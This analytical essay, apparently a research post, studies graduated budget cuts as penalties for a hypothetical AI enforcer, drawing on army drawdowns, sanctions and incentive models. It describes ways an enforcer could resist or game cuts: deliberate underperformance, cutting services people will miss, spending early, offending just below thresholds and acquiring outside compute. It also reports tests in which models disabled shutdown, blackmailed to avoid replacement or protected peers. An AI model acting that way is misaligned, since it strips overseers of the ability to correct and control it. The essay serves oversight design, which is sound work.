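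Nobody can store an idle processor's hours and return them later, so a cut in computing time is harder to undo than a cut in money, which funders can repay late. To avoid ending a cut early, funders could set a minimum length for it and require anyone who shortens it to publish the reason. If they need more protection during an emergency, they could buy it from a substitute enforcer before restoring the computing time.

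### More willingness to cut, less lasting improvement

Funders imposed partial cuts more readily than total ones in at least two of the three cases. Nursing home regulators regularly fined homes but seldom terminated them, and the EU withheld billions of euros from Hungary but never came close to suspending the country's vote. The evidence is weaker for foreign aid, because donors avoid enforcing many of their conditions, even though they suspend budget support more easily than other aid.

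The voting rules explain part of the difference, along with the size of the sanction, because Hungary's allies could have blocked both sanctions if both had needed unanimity. Funders who share control of an enforcer's budget should decide in advance how many of them must approve each cut, because a small cut that any one of them can veto may be no more credible than a large one.

The evidence on whether withholding money changes conduct is more discouraging. Many of the nursing homes improved only until the threat had passed. Malawi and Kenya made lasting changes to their elections, but Ethiopia's government resisted. Cheeseman and colleagues report that researchers generally doubt that suspending aid changes recipients' behaviour much. Orbán's government met the EU's conditions on judicial independence but not those on corruption.

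The biggest change in Hungary came when voters replaced the government that had resisted the cut. The frozen money may have helped Magyar win, but its effect is impossible to separate from those of the economy, corruption and 16 years of the same government. A defiant AI enforcer would have no electorate to vote it out, so its funders would have to replace it themselves. A partial cut might therefore only give them time to prepare a substitute.

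It is also too early to know whether Hungary's reforms will last. In *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, Freund (2026), a member of the European Parliament, reported after visiting Budapest that the new laws largely met the EU's conditions but their effect in practice remained to be seen. The recovery fund will make only one payment to Hungary under its regular procedure, so the EU cannot threaten to withhold a later instalment. It can still block regional funding, but the rules for its next budget, from 2028 to 2034, are under negotiation. Italy's government wants to abolish financial conditions tied to the rule of law, and its minister for European affairs said that no such condition "is admissible" (Il Foglio, *Funds released to Hungary*, 2026).

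## Military drawdowns: cutting the budget of those who hold force

Armies are the closest human comparison to AI enforcers because they can turn on the governments that pay them. An AI enforcer with authority to shut down other systems might have a similar power over its funders. Hungary, by contrast, could delay the EU's decisions but could not use force against the EU.

A military drawdown is a planned reduction of a force in stages. Governments usually carried out drawdowns because a war had ended or money had run out, not to punish the force. Drawdowns are therefore poor evidence of whether budget cuts improve conduct, but they do show how an armed force responds when its budget shrinks.

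### England's army in 1647

Parliament created the New Model Army in 1645, and within about a year it had defeated King Charles I. The Power of Petitioning's *1647, thirteen officers of the Kentish regiment complain about their commander* gives three reasons why some members of Parliament then wanted to be rid of the army: it was expensive, some of its soldiers wanted more social change than many members would accept, and Parliament needed a force to fight in Ireland.

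By then the infantry's pay was 18 weeks late and the cavalry's 42 weeks, according to RAPC Association's *Notes on Army Pay 1642 to 1711*. Parliament proposed to send 12,000 of the troops to Ireland and did not mention the arrears. When the soldiers petitioned, Parliament offered them six weeks' pay, a third of what it owed the infantry and a seventh of what it owed the cavalry. Each regiment elected two representatives, called Agitators, and Parliament responded by ordering the army to disband.

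Parliament planned to disband the infantry one regiment at a time, in separate places, starting on 1 June. The first regiment mutinied before the commissioners could pay it off. A few days later the regiments gathered near Newmarket and resolved not to disband until Parliament had redressed all their grievances. History Today's *New Model Army Sign Solemn Engagement* describes how their general, Thomas Fairfax, used the meeting to unite officers and men and regain control. Parliament now faced the whole army at once, and soldiers marched into London that August. In December 1648 they forcibly excluded members who wanted a settlement with the king.

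Besides wanting their pay, the soldiers feared prosecution for what they had done in the war, and many had political demands. But they did not oppose every reduction. In December 1647, according to a document on British History Online, Fairfax and his council asked Parliament for regular pay and an end to new arrears, partly to make it easier to disband surplus soldiers.

### The same army in 1660

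Thirteen years later Parliament disbanded a much larger army without a revolt. Appleby, in *Cromwell’s Whelps*, puts it at around 50,000 soldiers in May 1660, when Charles II returned from exile. Charles had promised to pay their arrears. George Monck, the commander-in-chief, had dismissed disaffected officers and promoted others who would accept the king. He had also kept his own regiments loyal by paying them regularly, and he pressed for the rest of the army to be paid regularly too.

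British History Online's *An Act for the speedy disbanding of the Army and Garrisons* required officials to write the name of each regiment's or garrison's commander on a slip of paper, seal the slips and put them in a glass. Commissioners drew as many as three names at a time, read them out and disbanded those units before drawing again. Soldiers received their back pay, counted from March 1659 by the modern calendar, when they disbanded. Anyone who refused to go, or persuaded others to refuse, lost all of it and faced punishment as a mutineer. The infantry had to hand in every weapon except their swords.

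The regiments most closely tied to the new government, including Monck's own, were disbanded last, along with a few garrison companies. The commissioners from the House of Commons earned a penny for every pound they paid out, which gave them a reason not to delay.

The procedure made a joint revolt harder to organise. Regiments whose names were still in the glass would lose their back pay if they rebelled, and those already paid had few weapons left. Because the order was random, no regiment could predict its turn or claim that Parliament had singled it out.

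Parliament badly underestimated the cost of disbanding the army. Appleby reports that it came to £835,819, not counting the forces in Dunkirk, Ireland and elsewhere, and that by the end of 1660 Parliament had passed eight Acts to pay for it. People were slow to pay the new poll tax, and the government's debt to the soldiers grew by thousands of pounds while it waited for the money. In early November it still needed £422,000. A letter from that month in Taylor's *England under Charles II. from the Restoration to the Treaty of Nimeguen* mentions a new tax of £70,000 a month for six months, with two cavalry and seven infantry regiments left to disband.

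The government never raised enough to pay off everyone. In 1662 it sent about 4,500 veterans to fight for Portugal, and only 800 of them were still alive and serving when peace came in 1668. The king also kept a few old regiments, such as Monck's, which, according to the National Army Museum, disbanded and immediately mustered again as part of a new royal force of 5,000.

| | 1647 | 1660–61 |
|---|---|---|
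| Back pay | Six weeks offered to men owed 18 or 42 | Arrears since March 1659, paid on disbanding |
| Sequence | One regiment at a time, at separate places | Up to three units at a time, drawn by lot |
| Officers | Many sided with their men | Monck had removed opponents |
| Later work | Service in Ireland | Royal guards for some, civilian trades for most, Portugal for others |
| Result | The army revolted and later purged Parliament | The army disbanded, though robberies and plots followed |

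Both plans proceeded in stages, so staging alone cannot explain why only one worked. Full payment was probably the most important difference, but the purge of officers and the wide support for the king's return also mattered. For an AI enforcer, which accumulates no back pay, the nearest equivalent might be a budget that its funders promised to restore after an earlier cut. If they started a new reduction before keeping that promise, they would repeat Parliament's mistake of 1647.

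### Furloughs for Washington's soldiers

As the American War of Independence was ending, Congress was short of money and far behind with its army officers' pay. The officers also doubted that it would honour its promise of half pay for life. In March 1783 an anonymous letter circulated among George Washington's officers at Newburgh, New York, urging them to refuse to disband if peace came and to refuse to fight if the war continued. Washington met the officers on 15 March and talked them out of it. A week later Congress replaced the promised pensions with five years' full pay.

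Congress had little cash, so at the end of May it decided to send most of the soldiers home on furlough, or temporary leave. Soldiers on furlough still belonged to the army and could be called back, so Congress could empty the camps without first settling its debts. The men left in small groups that summer, many before receiving the notes for three months' pay that Congress had promised. In the autumn, with the soldiers scattered across the states, Congress made the discharge permanent.

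The furloughs did not prevent a mutiny. In June about 80 soldiers marched from Lancaster to Philadelphia and joined others in the barracks there. On 21 June several hundred of them surrounded the building where Congress was meeting and demanded their pay. Pennsylvania's leaders would not call out the militia, so Congress fled to Princeton. The mutiny collapsed as Washington's troops approached.

Congress presented the first stage as reversible and avoided a confrontation with the main army. But the method depended on the soldiers being far apart. A soldier sent home to Massachusetts could not easily plan a revolt with one in Virginia, whereas copies of an AI enforcer in different data centres might stay in contact. Congress also needed the deception to work only once. If funders described a permanent cut as temporary, the enforcer and any successor that read the record would have good reason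 to doubt every later promise to restore a budget.

### Iraq's army in 2003

On 23 May 2003, L. Paul Bremer, the American official in charge of newly occupied Iraq, signed an order dissolving the country's defence ministry, armed services, Republican Guard and several intelligence agencies. In *US Blunders in Iraq*, Pfiffner (2010) counts 385,000 people in the armed forces, while other estimates run from 350,000 to 400,000. He also includes 285,000 people in the interior ministry among those affected, but the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, found that the order did not dissolve that ministry or the police.

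Ten weeks earlier, President George W. Bush's advisers had agreed to use Iraq's army to keep order after the invasion. American planes had dropped leaflets promising soldiers a place in the new army if they did not fight. By mid-May, Pfiffner reports, 137,000 men had registered to return. Bremer then ordered American officers to stop negotiating with them.

The order provoked protests because it ended the soldiers' income. Riots broke out in several cities, and on 13 June demonstrators wounded 16 soldiers under General David Petraeus, according to OODA Loop (2004). Ten days later the occupation authority promised monthly payments to former career soldiers. The Los Angeles Times article *The Line Stretches Nearly a Mile for Military Stipends in Baghdad* gives the rates as $50 for ordinary soldiers and up to $150 for generals. By early August the authority had paid 113,000 people in Baghdad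 a total of $6.8 million, or about $60 each. This total was tiny compared with the cost of the occupation, and the authority could have offered the payments from the beginning.

Critics say the order fed the insurgency that followed. Pfiffner argues that it left hundreds of thousands of men humiliated and jobless, many of them armed and trained, and that officers believed the Americans had broken a promise. Ahmed Hashim, an academic quoted by RSIS, calls the decision "absolutely critical" in turning low-level violence into an insurgency.

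Bremer disagreed. In a 2007 article republished by Almendron, *How I Didn't Dismantle Iraq's Army*, he wrote that the army had already dissolved itself by the time Baghdad fell on 9 April. He told National Review that recalling it would have meant forcing Shia conscripts back under Sunni officers, and that Kurdish leaders had threatened to secede. Jonathon Riley, a British general who helped train the new army, told the Iraq Inquiry that Bremer had no choice.

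Bremer was right that most of the soldiers had gone home, but this does not answer the criticism about pay and promises. The registrations suggest that many soldiers expected to come back. The order very probably made the insurgency worse, though nobody can say by how much. A week earlier, Bremer had also barred senior members of the deposed Baath Party from government jobs, which angered many of the same people, and the occupiers had too few troops to keep the peace.

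The most useful lesson for AI enforcers may be that cutting off the soldiers' money did not take away their weapons or skills. Pfiffner notes that men without an income could be recruited by any insurgent group that could pay them. Funders would make the same mistake if they closed an enforcer's computing account but left its access keys working, or left copies of it on other people's machines. A rule-breaking group could then supply the missing processors and use the enforcer for its own purposes.

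### Cutting spare capacity first

The mildest first stage might be to cut spare capacity held for surges. Armies keep much of theirs in reserve units, whose members have civilian jobs and train part-time. The United States had kept many of these units to reinforce Europe in a war with the Soviet Union, and it needed fewer when the Cold War ended. In March 1992 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed removing about 140,000 positions from the National Guard and reserves over two years.

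Congress allowed only part of this cut. Almost every member had reserve units at home, and state governors relied on the National Guard after floods and riots. Supporters of the reserves could point out that the government had called up more than 200,000 reservists for the Gulf War a year earlier. During the 1990s the reserves, which were the country's spare capacity, shrank by about a quarter, while the full-time forces it used every day shrank by about a third.

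The United States later needed the reserves again, and at times in 2005 they supplied around 40% of American troops in Iraq. If the government had cut them as deeply as the Pentagon wanted, it would have noticed little effect in the 1990s but might have been short of soldiers ten years later.

Suppose an AI enforcer has 1,000 processors and uses 800 of them on an ordinary day, but needs all 1,000 on ten days a year. If its funders cut 150, it works normally on 355 days and is 15% short on the other ten. If every day matters equally, people lose only about 0.4% of the year's protection. But the busiest days may be the most dangerous. If each of them matters 20 times as much as an ordinary day, the loss rises to more than 5%, slightly too much for the cut to be credible in the earlier worked example. Rule-breaking AI systems that learned of the cut could also deliberately cause a surge in demand.

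Cutting spare capacity first therefore makes sense for short penalties at quiet times, or when a substitute can handle a surge. The American case also suggests that the cut may meet political resistance even when everyday protection does not suffer. The hospitals and banks that an enforcer protects might lobby to keep its spare processors, as governors did for the National Guard. But the cut may do little to deter an enforcer that does not value processors it seldom uses.

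### Why an army may not believe a promise

Governments can often avoid a revolt by promising to treat soldiers well after a reduction, but the soldiers may doubt that the government will keep its promise once they are too weak to enforce it. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models this problem. In the model, a new democracy inherits a large army that an earlier regime used to suppress protest. The democracy has no use for the army and will disband it the following year, but until then the soldiers can attempt a coup.

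The government can prevent the coup only by paying each soldier at least

γ × β/(1 − β) × (M − a)

in the one year it has left. Here γ is the chance that a coup succeeds, M is what a soldier would earn each year under military rule, a is what the soldier would earn each year as a civilian in the democracy, and β is the value today of a unit of income next year. The payment has to be large because one year's pay must make up for everything the soldier could have gained from military rule in later years.

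Suppose M is 3, a is 1 and β is 0.9. To prevent a coup, the government must pay each soldier 1.8 if the coup has a 10% chance of success, and 3.6 if the chance is 20%. But in the model no government can pay its soldiers more than M, because a military regime already collects as much tax as possible and spends it all on them. The democracy can therefore prevent a coup only if γ, the coup's chance of success, is below about 17%. Above that, the soldiers attempt one, even though it damages the economy and both sides would have preferred a reliable promise of future pay.

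An oligarchy that plans to keep using the army needs to pay only β(γM + (1 − γ)a) each year, which is 1.26 in the example when γ is 20%. The soldiers accept less because they expect the payments to continue.

The same reasoning leads to the paper's most surprising result. If a foreign enemy threatens the country, the democracy also needs its army, so its promises of future pay become more believable. Let λ be the yearly chance that the threat disappears. The highest γ at which the government can still prevent a coup is then

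(1 − β)(1 − β(1 − λ))/(βλ) × M/(M − a).

If the threat is certain to disappear within a year (λ = 1), the limit is again about 17%. If it has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, the limit rises to about 32%, so a government that expects to need its soldiers for another decade can keep the peace with a more dangerous army.

Events after the English army disbanded suggest that soldiers have reason to be suspicious. In December 1660, when most of the regiments had gone, the government quietly ended the pensions paid from two military hospitals to about 6,500 wounded veterans and widows. Appleby also cites the historian Ian Green's suggestion that the army's existence may have delayed a harsh religious settlement until 1662. By the time the new law drove Puritan ministers out of the Church of England, many of the soldiers who might have resisted were in Portugal. In America, many of Washington's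 officers received certificates for the five years' pay they had been promised, and sold them at a steep loss long before the government honoured them.

Abolishing an army can also go smoothly when it is too weak to resist. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949, after a short civil war had destroyed much of it, and has never restored it. Acemoglu and colleagues credit this decision with helping to make the country the most stable democracy in Latin America. In their model, an army this weak has a low γ, so the government needs to promise it very little.

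In the model, soldiers want income and can take over the state. An AI enforcer might want neither money nor power, but the commitment problem would still arise if it cared about something its future budget would let it do and had more influence over its funders now than it would have after the cut. Repeated dealings with its funders would not solve the problem, because an enforcer that no longer exists cannot punish them for breaking a promise.

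### Whether poorly funded armies rebel more often

Statistical evidence gives some support to the idea that armies stage coups for money. The economist Gabriel Leon found in 2014 that coups were more likely in countries that spent a relatively small share of their income on the military, and that military spending rose more after successful coups than after failed ones. The second finding is stronger evidence because both groups of countries had unhappy soldiers and an attempted coup, and differed mainly in whether the coup succeeded.

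Leon's results concern how much governments spent on their militaries, not how suddenly they cut that spending. A country that has always had a small military budget may differ in many ways from one that has just halved a large one. Governments that fear a coup may also raise military spending to prevent it, which would make a link between low spending and coups harder to detect. The evidence supports a general warning that an underfunded force can be dangerous, but it doesn't show whether a 5% cut is safer than a 25% one. It also comes entirely from human soldiers, who rely on their wages to support their families.

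### When a first cut is a warning to act

A force that expects to lose everything has a reason to act before the first cut, because it will never be stronger. Suppose an army has 100 units, and each unit's pay is worth 0.2 a year to the army. At full strength, a revolt has a 20% chance of success. It would gain the army 200 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so it is worth 40 on average.

If the government plans to keep 75 units next year, 50 the year after, 25 in the third year and none after that, the army can expect only 30 by going along, so it does better to revolt immediately. If it believes the cuts will stop at 75 units for at least four years, it can expect 60 and should stay loyal. The first cut is the same size in both cases, but the army makes opposite decisions because of what it expects to follow.

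A government that does intend to disband the army can still keep the peace by paying the soldiers. If it promises back pay worth 15, due only to units that disband peacefully, the army can expect 45 by going along, so it accepts. Parliament did roughly this in 1660. In 1647 the soldiers had no such reason to wait. Parliament had ignored their arrears, and the order to disband separately probably looked like an attempt to deal with each regiment before the others could help it.

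The sample schedule for an AI enforcer is safer than a full drawdown because each cut has a published size and an end date. But the schedule can reassure the enforcer only if it believes the dates, and it will have no evidence either way until its funders first restore a budget. Restoring the first cut in full and on time may therefore matter more than the size of the cut. AI models have acted to prevent their own replacement in some tests, so if the enforcer took a 5% cut as the start of its replacement, even this mild penalty could provoke resistance.

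Preparing a substitute makes the threat of total defunding more believable, but it also makes the enforcer harder to reassure. Like the army without a foreign enemy, an enforcer that its funders no longer need has less reason to believe they will restore its budget. Funders could reduce this problem by guaranteeing the enforcer and its substitute each a minimum share of the work for several years, as long as neither commits a grave offence. The guarantee would be more convincing if funders also needed the consent of the hospitals and banks that rely on the enforcers to withdraw it.

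Funders who have decided to end an enforcer's budget permanently should first revoke its access keys and its authority to shut down other systems, with the substitute ready to take over at that moment. They should do this before announcing even a small cut. Parliament could not disarm 50,000 soldiers in advance, so it had to pay them to hand over their weapons. The funders of an AI enforcer may be able to change its permissions within minutes, if they have kept control of them.

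## How an enforcer can respond to a partial cut

An enforcer that has lost a tenth of its budget still operates and may react in ways that make the cut worse for humans than they expected, whereas one that has lost its access keys and its whole budget can do little in response. Most of the evidence is about police officers, government agencies and states, which may have reasons to react that an AI enforcer lacks.

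### Working less

Police officers in New Jersey could not legally strike. If pay negotiations failed, the city and the police union each proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) examined 383 of these rulings, made in 255 cities between 1978 and 1996. The arbitrators' choices were hard to predict, and before the rulings, cities where the police lost looked much like cities where they won, so comparing the two groups is close to a randomized experiment.

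On average, cities offered police unions a 6.1% pay rise and the unions asked for 7.7%. A union that lost still got a rise, about 1.5 percentage points smaller than it wanted, but the difference was enough to change how officers worked. Over the next year, the number of crimes officers solved by arrest rose by about 6 a month per 100,000 residents where they had won and fell by about 10 where they had lost, a gap equal to 12% of the average.

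In cities where the police had lost, the people they arrested were also less likely to go to prison, perhaps because officers gave prosecutors less help. Reported crime rose by about 5.5% after a loss, though the estimate is imprecise. Officers did not reduce their effort on murder and rape. Their performance fell more when the award was further below their request, which suggests they were reacting to disappointment as well as to the pay itself.

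An AI enforcer may not feel disappointment, but it could deliberately hold back work to make the cut more harmful to humans. In the earlier example, the largest credible cut was 33 units out of 100. Suppose the enforcer also does 8% less with the remaining 67 units, roughly the fall in arrests after a lost ruling. Humans then get the protection that about 62 units would normally provide. They lose 6.7 instead of 5, so the cut is no longer credible, and the largest credible cut falls to about 27 units.

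To notice an enforcer holding back after a cut, funders need to know what honest work on a smaller budget looks like. Before any offence, they could run the enforcer at 95% of its budget for a week and record how many cases it examines and how many planted violations it finds. Much worse results during a real 5% penalty would be evidence that it was holding back. An enforcer could also slack during the trial week, so a rival working on the same reduced budget would be a useful second comparison. Mas's findings are another reason to publish penalties in advance, since a cut the enforcer already expects disappoints it less.

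### Cutting what people will miss most

An enforcer that has to drop some of its work could drop the part that people would miss immediately. Something like this may have happened to American air travellers in April 2013, after automatic spending cuts took effect across the US government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had to cut its spending by about $636 million that year.

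The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)* reports that the agency began sending its staff home on unpaid leave on 21 April. Every air traffic controller, at busy and quiet airports alike, lost one day of work in each two-week pay period. This delayed about 3% to 4% of flights, with the worst delays around New York. On 25 April the Senate voted to let the FAA move up to $253 million from airport grants and other programmes into its operations, and the House agreed the next day. The FAA suspended the unpaid leave on 27 April. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) said the money would also keep open 149 small-airport control towers that the FAA had planned to close.

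Politicians disagreed about whether the FAA had caused the delays on purpose. The bill's sponsor in the House accused the administration of playing "shameful politics" (Congressional Record, 2013). *Flight delays* (Lowy, 2013) reported that Michael Huerta, who ran the FAA, said officials could find no way to save the money without unpaid leave. The FAA also read the law as requiring the same proportional cut in every account except airport grants, and 71% of its operations account went on salaries and benefits. But agencies generally had considerable discretion over which employees to send home. The evidence does not settle whether the delays were deliberate. An AI enforcer's funders might be just as uncertain, because they would see a backlog of unchecked payments but not whether the enforcer could have avoided it.

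The remedy is for funders to choose what the enforcer stops doing. Congress did something similar when it moved the cut from flights to airport construction, where travellers would take much longer to notice. Funders may not know which tasks matter most, and the enforcer has a reason to mislead them once it faces a penalty, so they could ask it to rank its tasks while its record is clean. They could then suspend a low-ranked task for a few days to see whether more violations get through.

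A cut also has a larger effect when it comes late in the budget year. Taking 5% of an annual budget halfway through the year cuts the remaining half by 10%. The FAA's operations account lost about 5% of its money for the year, but controllers were due to lose a tenth of their working days, partly because more than half the budget year had already passed.

### Spending early

An enforcer could also keep spending at its old rate after the cut. If it lost 10% of a budget that runs from January to December, it would run out of money in late November. Its funders would then have to restore the missing 10% or go without protection until the new year.

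An agency can deliberately use up its yearly budget so early that its need for more money becomes urgent. Schelling calls this tactic "coercive deficiency", a phrase he takes from the economist Arthur Smithies. He includes it among cases where weakness helps in bargaining, because a party that can no longer prevent the damage leaves the other side to pay for preventing it.

American agencies used the tactic for much of the 19th century. They spent a year's funding before the year ended, and Congress often provided more rather than let their work stop, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1870 Congress passed the first part of what is now called the Antideficiency Act, which barred agencies from spending more than Congress had given them.

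The ban on overspending did not work at first. Some agencies had employees do extra work "voluntarily" and left Congress to deal with the employees' claims for payment. According to Candreva (2019), in *The Federal Antideficiency Act at 150*, a 1905 law added criminal penalties and required agencies to receive their money in installments. The law also allowed waivers, but departments used them so freely that Congress restricted the waivers a year later. Candreva counted 228 violations between the 2006 and 2017 fiscal years, which were small relative to the agencies' budgets. He judged the Act effective against overspending, though not against waste.

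Apportionments, the portions in which a budget is released, usually cover a quarter of the year, according to GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005). Funders of an AI enforcer would need shorter ones. Even if they released its reduced budget monthly, an enforcer that kept spending at the old rate would run out about three days before the end of each month. A limit on tokens per minute is safer because the enforcer cannot use the next minute's tokens early. The enforcer also needs a reserve for surges, which funders should release only when another source confirms the surge.

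Two features of the American system would be dangerous to copy. The Act lets employees work without funding in emergencies that threaten life or property, and an enforcer could claim that nearly everything it does falls under such an exception. The Act also forces much of the US government to close when Congress fails to agree on new funding, as happened for 42 full days from 1 October 2025. If an enforcer's funders missed the date for an instalment because they disagreed, they could accidentally defund it completely. They could avoid this by having the last instalment repeat until they agree on a new one.

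### Leaving the threat alive

Humans may have less reason to fund an enforcer if the rule-breakers it fights disappear, so the enforcer could protect its budget by leaving some rule-breakers in place.

*Why Some Persistent Problems Persist* (Powell 2019) starts from a similar difficulty between the United States and Pakistan. In January 2018 the US government suspended security aid until Pakistan took decisive action against the Afghan Taliban and the allied Haqqani network. A former American ambassador explained that Pakistan expected the United States to lose interest eventually, and that if Pakistan had made an enemy of the Taliban by then, it would have to face them alone.

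In Powell's model, a principal pays an agent in every round until the agent solves a problem. The agent takes the payment and then decides how hard to try, which determines the chance that it solves the problem in that round. Once it succeeds, the payments stop and the agent bears a new cost in every later round. Neither side can bind itself to a promise. The highest chance of success per round that the principal can induce is

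β(1 − β)(x + d) / [β(1 − β)(x + d) + a − βd],

where x is the payment, a is the agent's cost per round after solving the problem, d is its cost per round if the principal steps in and solves the problem directly, and β is the value today of a unit in the next round.

Suppose the principal can pay at most 10 a round, solving the problem costs the agent 1 a round afterwards, and the agent loses nothing if the principal steps in.

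| Value of next round's unit (β) | Highest chance of a solution per round | Average number of rounds until solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9% | 11 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 101 |

The more patient the agent is, the longer the problem lasts, because a patient agent gives more weight to a cost that never ends. The principal can see exactly how hard the agent is trying, so better monitoring would not help. Yet when both sides are patient, the principal would rather pay the agent than solve the problem directly.

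Permanently lowering the payment slightly reduces the chance of a solution. If the payment falls from 10 to 9 when β is 0.99, the chance falls from 9% to about 8%. A temporary penalty for a specific offence is different, but funders who respond to slow progress by permanently paying less may slow it further.

Powell's model suggests two remedies. The agent would solve the problem immediately if the principal could commit to a suitable reward afterwards. For an enforcer, that means a budget that doesn't shrink when violations do, much as a town pays its fire brigade in years with few fires. Tying the baseline to the number of processors monitored, rather than the number of violations found, would help prevent such cuts. The agent also tries harder if it would suffer when the principal steps in. With β at 0.99, raising this loss, d, from 0 to 0.5 nearly doubles the chance of a solution, from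 9% to 17%. Similarly, an enforcer that wanted to keep its work would try harder if a substitute could take over.

The model applies only if an enforcer's success can make the enforcer unnecessary. People will presumably keep building new AI systems, some of which will break the rules, so an enforcer may never run out of work. The temptation to hold back is more realistic for an enforcer with a narrow task, such as breaking up a single group of colluding trading agents. Funders could give that enforcer another task before it finishes.

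### Offending in small steps

Schelling noted that the target of a threat, like the threatener, can act in steps. If the threatener can retaliate only on a large scale, the target can make each step of its offence so small that none seems to justify the response. The target may also rush through a first step that commits it to the rest.

Graduated cuts are a partial answer, because they give funders a small penalty for a small offence. But every schedule of cuts has thresholds, and an enforcer can stay just below them. Schelling wanted threats to define the forbidden act precisely, since vague limits let both sides pretend that nobody has crossed them. However, an enforcer that knows the precise limits also knows how much it can do without triggering a cut.

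Suppose funders plant 50 violations a month. An honest enforcer misses 1% of them by accident, and a dishonest one hides a further 2%. If funders penalise an enforcer that misses three or more in a month, they will wrongly penalise the honest one about 1% of the time but catch the dishonest one only about 19% of the time. Over a year, funders plant 600 violations, of which the honest enforcer misses 6 on average and the dishonest one 18. If funders penalise an enforcer that misses 12 or more in a year, they will wrongly penalise the honest one about 2% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 95% of the time.

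Funders should therefore keep a running total as well as judging each incident. A yearly count is slow, so they could check the total monthly against a limit that rises through the year. They would need to set the limits high enough to avoid repeatedly accusing an honest enforcer.

### Finding other resources

A gradual cut gives an enforcer time to replace what it is losing. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott make the same argument about states in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a large study of 20th-century sanctions first published in 1985. They advise governments to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength, because slow pressure gives the target time to find new suppliers and allies and to rally its people against a foreign enemy.

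Later research offers some support. Sajjad Dizaji and Peter van Bergeijk estimated in 2013 that a loss of oil income would put the most pressure on Iran's political system in the early years, and that the effect would wear off after about six or seven. The European Union agreed in June 2022 to ban most Russian oil arriving by sea, but the ban on crude took effect only in December. By then Russia was selling far more of its oil to India and China. Sudden pressure can also fail. Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia continued the war.

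The European Union delayed the oil ban because several of its members needed time to find other supplies. Funders of an AI enforcer would likewise need time to replace its services. In their advice, Hufbauer and his colleagues assume that the government imposing a sanction can bear its full cost at once, and funders who could do that would have little need for graduated cuts. Funders who depend on the enforcer never had the option of a sudden total cutoff, so they don't lose it by cutting gradually.

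Whoever controls the budget can still make small cuts quickly. A published schedule has to state the size of each cut, but not exactly when it will happen. If a 15% cut takes effect within a minute, the enforcer has no time to replace what it loses in advance, while a reduction phased in over three months gives it plenty.

Another agency or a bank may still lend the enforcer processors during a long penalty. Funders could prevent this by limiting the total computing power the enforcer may use from all sources and binding every supplier to that limit. They would also need to check that the enforcer was not using processors they did not know about.

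An enforcer may also adapt by wasting less. If it learns to do the same work with 950 processors as it did with 1,000, the cut penalizes it less, but humans get the same protection for less money. Funders should probably welcome this and lower the baseline only after a delay. Otherwise the enforcer would learn that becoming more efficient reduces its budget.

### Resisting the cut

Armies have revolted when governments tried to shrink them, and an AI enforcer might similarly try to stop a budget cut from taking effect. Several research groups have tested how AI models behave when they face shutdown or replacement.

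In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published the same year, Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. Many resorted to blackmail when they learned of plans to replace them, and some did so in more than nine trials out of ten. In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that some models also interfered with the shutdown of another model. If enforcers behaved this way, funders could not trust one enforcer to carry out a cut on another.

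Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined Palisade's test and found that the models stopped resisting shutdown when told clearly that it took priority over the task. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction to follow and were not trying to survive. Palisade replied that clearer instructions had not stopped every model from resisting in its own later tests.

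Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options, and said it had not seen this behaviour in real use. But one of its models used blackmail much more often when its output described the situation as real than when its output described it as a test. This makes the result harder to dismiss as role-play, although a model's written statements about its beliefs may be unreliable.

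None of these tests took away part of a model's computing power, money or data as a penalty. The threats Anthropic describes include replacement and limits on a model's freedom to act on its own, and such limits come closer to a partial cut in permissions. In a 2025 simulation by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, language-model agents needed energy to stay alive, and some attacked others to get it when it was very scarce, but the scarcity was part of their environment rather than a punishment. How an AI system would respond to losing 5% of its budget for 30 days is therefore unknown. It has less to gain by resisting than a model facing replacement, but resistance may seem less risky if it expects only another small cut in return.

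The dispute over motives affects which precautions will work. If models resist because their instructions conflict, funders can tell the enforcer plainly that a budget cut takes priority over unfinished checks. If some resist for other reasons, clearer instructions will not be enough. The controls should be in a system that the enforcer cannot change, and the people who operate them should not rely on the enforcer's reports of whether the cut has taken effect.

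Giving the enforcer a way to object to a cut may also help. In a 2025 study based on Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Francesca Gomez gave some models a channel for reporting concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average rate of blackmail fell from about 39% without any precautions to about 1% with the channel. Funders could promise an enforcer a similar review but keep the cut in force during it, because otherwise the enforcer could delay every penalty by appealing.

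An enforcer that tampers with a 5% cut commits a much worse offence than the one the cut was meant to punish. Its funders would have good reason to treat the tampering as an attack and use the emergency stop. They would also have learned, while they still had most of their protection, that the enforcer would not let them reduce its budget.
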